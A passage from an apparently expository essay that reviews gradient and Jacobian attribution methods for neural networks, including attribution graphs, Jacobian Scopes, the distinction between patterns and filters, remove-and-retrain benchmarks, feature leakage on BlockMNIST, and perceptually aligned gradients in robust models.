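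Golden then applied a singular value decomposition to the matrices and found the tokens nearest to the leading singular vectors. For Llama 3.2 3B, which predicted "most", the output vectors often corresponded to "most" and "one", and the input vectors to words from the prompt such as "bridge" and "Marin". Only a few singular values were large, so Golden concludes that the model's computation for a prompt takes place in a very low-dimensional space.

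The identity alone can't support that conclusion. For this model and prompt, the eight matrices have about 75 million entries, and the identity places only 3,072 conditions on them. A rank-1 matrix can turn any nonzero vector into any other, so reconstructing a single output exactly never requires more than one dimension. The other singular values describe how the model would transform other embeddings if its gates stayed fixed, but the gates change with the input, and Golden notes that the detached Jacobian changes drastically even a short distance away.

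Golden considers this less of a problem for language models because their inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens, so nobody needs to know what happens between them. But people also ask what the model would have predicted if one word had been different. Changing a word changes the input embedding, and with it the attention weights and gates throughout the model. The detached Jacobian of the original prompt reproduces the original prediction exactly, but it may not give the right prediction for the changed prompt.

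One experiment does apply a detached Jacobian to new prompts. Golden computed this matrix at an intermediate layer for "The Golden Gate", multiplied it by the embeddings of another prompt, and mixed the result into that layer's values. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge. Gemma 3 12B continued a sentence about a trip to New York with a made-up Broadway show named after the bridge. So the matrix transfers some information about the concept to other inputs. Golden presents three examples as pilot results, and they don't show whether adding a fixed vector for the concept, a simpler and well-known technique, would work as well.

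### Relevance rules for transformers

Freezing also requires a choice that the reconstruction identity doesn't determine. Many language models use SwiGLU, which multiplies SiLU of one weighted sum by a second weighted sum. Golden freezes the SiLU factor and lets the signal pass through the other. Suppose the two sums are the inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, so the output is 0.731 · 2 = 1.46. Golden's choice gives the map (0, 0.731), which attributes the whole output to x₂. Freezing the second sum and the sigmoid inside SiLU instead gives (1.46, 0), which also reproduces the output exactly but attributes all of it to x₁.

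Layer-wise relevance propagation raises the same problem, because its basic rule for a smooth activation function multiplies the input by the frozen-gate map. Conservative propagation, which Ali and colleagues proposed for transformers in 2022, holds the attention weights and the normalisation divisors constant so that relevance is not lost at those layers. An attention layer then passes all its relevance to the values.

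AttnLRP, introduced in 2024, instead divides the relevance of a product equally between its factors. In the SwiGLU example, each input would receive 0.731. In an attention layer, half of the relevance goes to the attention weights and continues through the softmax to the queries and keys. A token that matters because it directs attention elsewhere can therefore receive credit. Dividing relevance equally is still a convention, as is giving it all to one factor.

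### Attribution graphs

A map over the input tokens leaves out the steps between input and output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use frozen gates to trace these steps inside a language model. They first train a substitute for the model's fully connected layers, built from millions of features. Each feature is active on few tokens and often corresponds to a recognisable concept. It reads from one layer through an encoder vector and writes to later layers through decoder vectors.

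An attribution graph connects the features that are active on one prompt. The strength of the connection from feature s to a later feature t is

A(s→t) = aₛ Σ_ℓ dₛ,ℓᵀ J_ℓᵀ eₜ

where aₛ is the activity of s, dₛ,ℓ is its decoder vector for layer ℓ, eₜ is the encoder vector of t, and J_ℓ is the Jacobian from layer ℓ to the place where t reads. This Jacobian treats the attention weights, the normalisation divisors and the outputs of the fully connected layers as constants. J_ℓᵀeₜ is therefore a backward map of feature t, and the connection is its dot product with what s wrote. A feature's total input before its activation function is exactly the sum of its incoming connections, which is the reconstruction identity again, with features and token embeddings in place of pixels.

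The features do not fully reproduce the original layers. In an 18-layer model, the best version of the substitute predicted the same next token as the original for 50% of test prompts. For the graph of a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the remaining errors as constants so that every activation matches the original. They point out that the two models may still use different mechanisms. The error terms make the outputs agree on this prompt whatever the features do, and they have no incoming connections that could explain them. To test the mechanism, Ameisen and colleagues change a feature's activity in the original model and check whether other features respond as the graph predicts. The responses were mostly in the predicted direction, with some deviations.

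In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the prompt introduces the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and begins its acronym with an N. The model completes it with "DAG". The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for writing their first letters, and from there to the answer. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by directing attention, which the graph doesn't show because the attention weights are frozen.

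Later work addresses this gap. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain attention patterns by interactions between features and add this information to the graphs. They can do this because an attention score before the softmax is a product of a query and a key, so if both are sums of features, the score splits into one term for each pair of features. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) also consider it crucial to tracing a model's computation to know why each part of an attention layer attends where it does.

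### Jacobian Scopes

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, keep the ordinary Jacobian, so their method includes the effect of moving attention weights and gates but doesn't add up to a score. They give each token t a single number,

influence = ‖vᵀJₜ‖

where Jₜ is the Jacobian of the model's final output vector with respect to the token's embedding, and v is a direction in the output space. The influence is the largest first-order change along v that a change of length 1 in the embedding could cause. One backward pass gives the influence of every token.

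The choice of v determines what the numbers explain. The Semantic Scope uses the weights of one possible next token, so it measures sensitivity of that token's logit. The Temperature Scope uses the direction of the output vector itself, whose length controls how confident the prediction is. The Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change alters the whole list of probabilities most. Liu and colleagues find this direction from the Fisher information matrix,

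F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

where W contains the weights that turn the output vector into logits and p is the list of probabilities. The leading eigenvector of F is the direction they need. It is useful when many next words would be acceptable, as in translation. For a line of Dante that has no word-for-word English equivalent, the Fisher Scope linked the uncertain next word to a whole phrase of the Italian.

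They tested the method with six models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on two tasks, predicting the last word of a passage and translating German into English. They deleted the most influential 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens by setting their embeddings to zero, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct token fell. The best Scope beat the better of two older methods, integrated gradients and gradient × input, in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. One comparison was inconclusive, and integrated gradients did better on translation with Gemma-3 4B.

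The gains were small. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on the first task, the summary measure (more negative is better) was −1.32 for the Fisher Scope, −1.28 for gradient × input and −0.26 for random deletion. Choosing the best of three Scopes for each combination also gives the Scopes a slight advantage over two older methods. Still, the Fisher and Temperature Scopes did well without using the correct token.

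These results suggest that local derivatives are a usable guide to which tokens matter, even though deleting a token is a large change and the derivatives hold only near the original input. Liu and colleagues did not include a frozen-gate map in the comparison, so it remains open whether ignoring how attention changes makes a map better or worse at finding the tokens a language model relies on.

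## Experiments on what an exact gradient shows

A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each input, but people tend to read a bright pixel in a gradient image as evidence the network used. Sensitivity and evidence can differ even in a linear model with two weights, which has no saturation or gate switching.

### A pixel that only cancels noise

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, give an example that builds on work by Haufe and colleagues (2014) on brain recordings. An image has two pixels,

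x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d

where s is the signal that a model should recover and d is an unrelated disturbance, the distractor. The weights (1, −1) recover the signal exactly, because x₁ − x₂ = s. The gradient is therefore (1, −1). It gives both pixels the same importance, although the second contains none of the signal.

The direction of the weights depends mostly on the distractor. If the second pixel recorded 2d instead of d, the weights would change to (1, −1/2), even though the signal would be unchanged. If half of the signal also reached the second pixel, so that x₂ = d + s/2, the weights would be (2, −2), which point in the same direction as the original weights, even though both pixels would contain the signal.

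Finding the signal requires information about how the data vary. Haufe and colleagues multiply the weights by the covariance matrix Σ of the inputs and divide by the variance of the output:

a = Σw / σ_y²

Suppose s and d are independent, with variances 1 and 4. The variances of the two pixels are then 5 and 4, and their covariance is 4, so

Σw = (5·1 − 4·1, 4·1 − 4·1) = (1, 0)

The output has a variance of 1, so a is also (1, 0). Kindermans and colleagues call this vector the pattern and the weights the filter. Both are adjoints of the same model, the filter under the ordinary dot product and the pattern under the inner products that Shu used to turn a gradient into an estimate of the input.

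Whether to show the pattern or the filter depends on what someone wants to know. If the pixels were two electrodes on a patient's scalp, a researcher looking for the source of the signal would need the pattern. An engineer predicting the effect of the second electrode failing would need the filter. If x₂ were stuck at zero, the model would output s + d, and its error would have four times the variance of the signal. The model relies on the second pixel, so the gradient correctly marks it. Kindermans and colleagues call existing methods incorrect because those methods fail to recover the signal in this example. That criticism applies only to maps meant to show the signal.

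Neuroscientists meet this problem often. Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017) write in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding* that maps of classifier weights are hard to read partly because the inputs are strongly correlated. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses the covariance formula to find which cortical areas contributed to a speech decoder's decisions, but the formula finds the areas whose activity varies with the decoder's output. An area that only helped to cancel noise would be missing from the map even though it contributed to the decisions.

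Gradient × input mixes the two questions. For s = 1 and d = 3, the pixels are (4, 3) and the product is (4, −3). The two entries of the product add up to the correct output of 1, but most of each entry comes from the distractor. Multiplying the filter by the pattern and the output gives (1, 0).

Kindermans and colleagues apply this idea to deep networks by estimating a pattern for every unit from training images. Their method PatternNet runs the usual backward pass with the patterns in place of the weights, and a variant called PatternAttribution uses the products of weights and patterns. A ReLU unit has to cancel distractors only when it is on, so the researchers estimate separate patterns for positive and negative sums.

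A test on VGG-16 subtracted the estimated signal from each unit's input and measured how well a linear model could still predict the unit's output from the remainder. If the estimate is good, the remainder should not help predict the output. In the higher layers, estimates based on the weights were not much better than estimates based on random directions, while the learned patterns removed far more of the information about the output. This is good evidence that the weights in a real network often differ from the signals they detect, as they do in the two-pixel model.

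A second test replaced 9-by-9-pixel patches of an image with their average colour, starting with the most relevant. PatternAttribution lowered the network's confidence fastest. A simpler version with one pattern per unit did worse than gradient × input, even though its patterns had captured the signal well in the convolutional layers. Finding the signal in each unit's input therefore doesn't guarantee a useful map of the whole image.

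### Adding the same function to every score

The gradient of a class score can also change when the classifier's decisions do not. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add an arbitrary function g of the image to the score of every class:

f̃_c(x) = f_c(x) + g(x), so ∇f̃_c = ∇f_c + ∇g

Softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. Adding g to every score multiplies both the exponential and the sum by e^g, so every probability stays the same.

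In the small network, let g be minus the first score. Adding g to both scores changes them at (2, 1) from 1 and 7 to 0 and 6, and changes their gradients from (3, −5) and (3, 1) to (0, 0) and (0, 6). The map of the first class is now blank for every image, but the network's probabilities are unchanged for every input. Choosing g(x) = ⟨p, x⟩ instead, where p is any picture, adds p to the map of every class.

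The difference between two scores is immune to this change because g cancels. For the small network, the gradient of the second score minus the first is (0, 6) in both versions. Log-probabilities are immune too:

∇log P_c = ∇f_c − Σ_k P_k ∇f_k

Adding g adds ∇g to the first term and subtracts Σ_k P_k ∇g = ∇g in the second, so the two changes cancel. The same holds for the gradients of probabilities and of the usual training loss, which is minus the log-probability of the correct class. When the network is almost certain of a class, the gradients of that class's probability and log-probability nearly vanish, so a difference between the top class and a rival is often the more practical choice.

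These gradients can still change sharply when the classifier changes only a little. Srinivas and Fleuret show this by adding a small, rapid sine wave to the loss, like the sine term in the earlier example of a noisy map. This problem differs from that of adding g to every score, which leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged. The sine wave makes a real, though tiny, change in how the network responds, and the new gradient describes that change correctly.

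The argument proves that a score's gradient can be arbitrary, but not that it is arbitrary in trained networks, whose maps usually have some relation to the object. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that the scores also describe how likely different images are. One can define a probability density over images and classes by

p(x, c) = exp(f_c(x)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the total probability 1. If all classes are equally common, the gradient of a score is then the gradient of log p(x | c), which points towards images that the model considers more typical of class c. Adding g multiplies the density of each image by e^g without changing the probability of each class given the image. Ordinary training on labels therefore leaves this part of the model undetermined. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that maps look sensible when the density happens to resemble that of real images.

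To test this, they trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-100. One used score matching, a technique that fits the gradient of a log-density to data without computing Z. It adds a multiple of

tr ∇²f_c + ½‖∇f_c‖²

to the training loss. A second network had a penalty designed to make the density worse, and a third had a simple penalty on the size of the gradient. They then generated images by repeatedly following each network's gradient from random inputs, and tested whether a separate classifier recognised the intended class.

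| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Density made worse | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |

The networks that generated better images also had clearer gradient maps, which supports the proposal. But the gradient penalty, which isn't designed to model density, was better than score matching at generating recognisable images, so smoothness may explain much of the improvement. The ordinary network's density was also a poor model of photographs in at least one respect, because it was higher for noisy images than for real ones.

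Srinivas and Fleuret also replaced the pixels that each map ranked lowest and measured how much accuracy the network kept. In one version, they used maps from all four networks to choose which pixels to replace in the ordinary network's inputs. Maps from the networks trained with score matching and with the gradient penalty preserved more accuracy than the ordinary network's own gradients. A map from a different network can therefore do well on a removal test by locating generally useful pixels. They recommend measuring accuracy or probabilities in such tests, because a change in a single score can come from g.

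### Removing pixels and retraining

Removal tests also have the problem that the altered images look unlike those the network was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues address this with remove-and-retrain (ROAR) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They compute a map for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. Srinivas and Fleuret used the same procedure to test FullGrad.

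An ordinary ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.68% on ImageNet. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore happened because the altered images were unlike those the first network was trained on. The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy, averaged over five runs, for different methods of choosing which 90% of pixels to replace.

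| Method for ranking pixels | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| Average of squared noisy gradients | 11.09% |
| Variance of noisy gradients | 10.41% |

Lower is better here, so the gradient did worse than a random ranking. This is partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by their signed values, which puts a pixel with a large negative derivative at the bottom. With squared values, the gradient and the other two basic methods did slightly better than random. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which keeps the signs when it averages, did no better than random.

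As in the FullGrad test, the new network can learn from features that the original one ignored. If two pixels contain the same information and the original network uses only one, removing that pixel will not lower the new network's accuracy. Hooker and colleagues repeat the test with different numbers of pixels removed to detect such redundancy, but this can't show which of the two pixels the original network used.

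The new network can also recognise the class from the shape of the removed region, such as a bird-shaped hole. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that this leakage can strongly affect the results and proposes a variant called ROAD to reduce it.

Both tests tend to favour blurry maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; presented at a workshop in 2026) compares removing scattered random pixels with removing one random rectangle. On a collection of bird photographs, accuracy was 71.0% after half of the pixels were removed at scattered positions and 28.2% after half were removed as a rectangle, although neither choice uses any information about the network. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so a network can largely fill in scattered gaps but not a large hole.

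They then blurred the maps of several methods before running the tests. Blurring can't add information about the network, because the filter uses only the finished map. Yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD result in 78 of 81, although some improvements were small. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found that smoothing its own maps improved their ROAR results on CIFAR-10.

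In a small example by Song and colleagues, an image consists of two random bits, and its label is the first bit. Depending on the network or method, some maps mark the first bit as important and others mark the second. Removing the second bit leaves the label visible. Processing every map so that it always marks the first bit improves the ROAR result, because removing the marked bit then always removes the label. But the processed map is the same for every network, so it contains no information about any of them. The same effect may explain part of the success of the two methods at the bottom of the table, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods tended to remove whole objects.

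### Comparing the largest and smallest derivatives

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, adapted ROAR to test whether pixels with larger derivatives are more useful than pixels with smaller ones. They keep only the fraction k of pixels with the largest derivatives in magnitude, set the rest to zero and train a new network. They then do the same with the smallest derivatives. The measure is the difference in accuracy:

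DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k − accuracy with the bottom k

A random ranking gives a DiffROAR of zero on average. A negative score means that the larger derivatives mark the less useful pixels. For example, if a network trained on the top 10% of pixels reached 60% accuracy and one trained on the bottom 10% reached 70%, DiffROAR would be −10 points.

For ordinarily trained networks, DiffROAR was positive for a fully connected network trained on photographs of house numbers and close to zero for one trained on pictures of clothing. For ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever k was below about 40%. Shah and colleagues also tested networks that had undergone adversarial training, in which each step alters the images to fool the network and then trains the network to classify them correctly. DiffROAR for these networks was positive at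 every value of k below 100%. With three other convolutional architectures and k = 20%, ordinary training gave a DiffROAR of about −5, 2 and 1 points, while adversarial training gave about 15.

DiffROAR probably shares some of ROAR's problems. The gradients of adversarially trained networks often trace the object, so the shape of the kept region may reveal the class. The comparison with the bottom pixels would not cancel this effect, because those pixels form a different shape. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that the method assumes the new network learns the same features as the original.

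### BlockMNIST

For this reason, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the location of the evidence is known, as it is in CLEVR-XAI for questions about scenes. Each image consists of two 28-by-28-pixel blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains the same square pattern in every image, so it has no information about the class. The digit is at the top in a random half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

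Both ordinary and adversarially trained networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly. Setting every pixel in the uninformative block to zero almost never changed the prediction. But the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues call the problem feature leakage. They suggest that an ordinary network's gradient for one image also marks places where evidence appears in other images. To test this, they trained new networks on images that always had the digit at the top. The ordinary gradients highlighted only the digit. These networks had learned to use only the top block, and their accuracy fell to about 55% when the digit was at the bottom.

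A simpler example shows why leakage can occur. Suppose an image has five positions. One contains 1 or −1, the others contain 0, and the label is the sign of the nonzero number. The score x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ classifies every image correctly, and its gradient is always (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). In the image (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), all the evidence is in the second position, but the gradient gives every position equal weight. The gradient is still correct, because placing −1 in the fourth position would lower the score from 1 to 0. Shah and colleagues prove that even when a very wide network with one hidden layer separates the classes by the largest possible margin, its gradient can have the same magnitude in every position where evidence can occur and be zero where it never does.

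The example also suggests why adversarial training helps. An attacker who may change each number by 0.35 can lower the score from 1 to 1 − 5·0.35 = −0.75, which reverses the decision. A more robust score ignores small values:

f(x) = Σⱼ [ReLU(xⱼ − 0.35) − ReLU(−xⱼ − 0.35)]

For the same image, this score is 0.65, and the attack can reduce it only to 0.30. The score's gradient is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), because the units for the empty positions are off. The map improved because the network is different.

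On ordinary networks, Shah and colleagues found leakage not only in gradients but also in integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion, which covers small patches of the image and measures the change in the score. The network's score responds to changes in the uninformative block, but its decision hardly ever depends on what the block already contains. Shah and colleagues accept that this response is natural, but warn that a person would easily misread the map as showing that the square pattern influenced the decision.

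Gradients from before and after training showed no correlation, which counts against the suggestion that noisy maps are mostly a remnant of the network's random initial weights.

### Gradients that look like objects

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues had already noticed in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that adversarially trained networks have gradients that look much more like the objects in the images. They plotted the gradient of the loss, so adding the same function to every score could not have produced the effect. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019), Kaur, Cohen and Lipton found similar gradients with randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its decisions over noisy copies of the image. The effect is therefore not limited to adversarial training.

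Clearer maps are not necessarily more accurate, because an ordinary network may rely on things that don't look like objects. Tsipras and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up dataset. One feature matches the label, 1 or −1, in 95% of examples. Each of d other features follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of η times the label. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, any one of these weak features barely predicts the label, but their average predicts it with more than 99% accuracy.

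An accurate classifier can give equal weight to all the weak features and ignore the strong one. Its gradient would look like a uniform grey field with a gap at the strong feature, the only one a person would notice, and this map would correctly show what the classifier uses. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.06 can reverse the average of the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy on this dataset has at most 19% accuracy under such an attack. A robust classifier can use the strong feature instead. Its map then makes sense to people because it shows that feature, but its accuracy is only 95%.

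Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer a geometric explanation for the clearer gradients. They model natural images as a curved surface, or manifold, that occupies a small part of the space of all possible pixel arrays. Changes along this surface turn one natural image into another, while changes perpendicular to it produce unnatural patterns such as static. They prove that, for very small Gaussian noise, a network responds less to perpendicular changes exactly to the extent that its gradient lies along the surface.

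The reason follows from the adjoint identity. Let P⊥ be the projection onto the perpendicular directions, g the gradient and u the noise. To first order, the perpendicular part of the noise changes the score by

⟨g, P⊥u⟩ = ⟨P⊥g, u⟩

The average square of this change is σ²‖P⊥g‖², compared with σ²‖g‖² for the full noise. Their ratio, ‖P⊥g‖²/‖g‖², is the fraction of the gradient's squared length that comes from its component off the surface. If natural images varied only in the first pixel of the small network, the gradient (3, −5) would have a ratio of 25/34, or about 74%.

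Training for robustness lowers this ratio because the network must respond to changes along the surface to tell classes apart, but not to changes perpendicular to it. A penalty on the gradient can therefore remove the perpendicular part without reducing accuracy on natural images. In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, moderate robust training reduced the response to perpendicular changes and left the response along the surface roughly constant. Stronger robust training reduced both responses, and accuracy fell steeply.

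Srinivas and colleagues measured how natural the gradients looked by comparing them with the gradient of log p(x | c) from a diffusion model, using a visual similarity metric that agrees well with human judgements. The similarity was highest at an intermediate level of robustness. A very robust network can therefore have worse gradient maps than a moderately robust one, as well as lower accuracy.

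They also argue that the gradient of the best possible classifier marks only the parts of an image that distinguish the classes. They define the other parts, the distractor, as pixels whose values are independent of the class. This definition is too weak to support the conclusion. In the two-pixel example, let the signal s be 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The second pixel, d, is independent of the class, but the best classifier needs it to cancel the disturbance in the first pixel. The argument requires a further assumption, such as that the distractor pixels are also independent of the rest of the image.

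The assumption is more plausible in their own test. They added the letter "A" to images of handwritten digits, where it contained no information that could help the network clean up the digit. They then compared the effects of noise on the letter and on the digit. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter, and adversarial training made this difference much larger.

Conversely, training a network to have clear gradients can make it more robust. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that training a network's class gradients to match the edges in its images gave 60% of the robustness of the best adversarial training. In principle, a network could match the edges by adding the same function to every class score, which would leave its decisions as vulnerable as before. The gain in robustness shows that the training changed the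 decisions too.

If a map is really a gradient and looks natural, that is some evidence that the network ignores many small, unnatural changes to its input. A natural-looking map is not good evidence that one explanation method is more accurate than another on the same network, because guided backpropagation can draw a clear picture of an image even when the network's weights are random.

### Do gradient maps help people?

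Hooker and colleagues note that people often prefer smoother maps because they look less noisy, but this preference doesn't show that the maps are useful. Shah and colleagues summarise two studies that tested usefulness more directly. In a randomised controlled trial, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) found that giving people explanations did not make them more accurate at a classification task. Adebayo and colleagues (2020) found that people failed to identify defective models from the maps and relied mainly on the models' predictions.

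Neither result implies that the maps were incorrect. In the first study, an accurate account of a model's mistake would help only someone who could recognise the mistake. The second task is closer to how developers would use a map, but whether they find a defect with it depends on the defect. If a model has learned to recognise boats by the water around them, a good map might make this obvious, but a fault that slightly changes the response to thousands of pixels could be invisible to a person even in an exact gradient.

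In a more direct study, researchers could show people a gradient map for a BlockMNIST image, ask what would happen if the square pattern disappeared, and compare their answers with the network's actual response. Someone who took the bright pixels as evidence for the decision would expect the prediction to change, but it would almost always stay the same.
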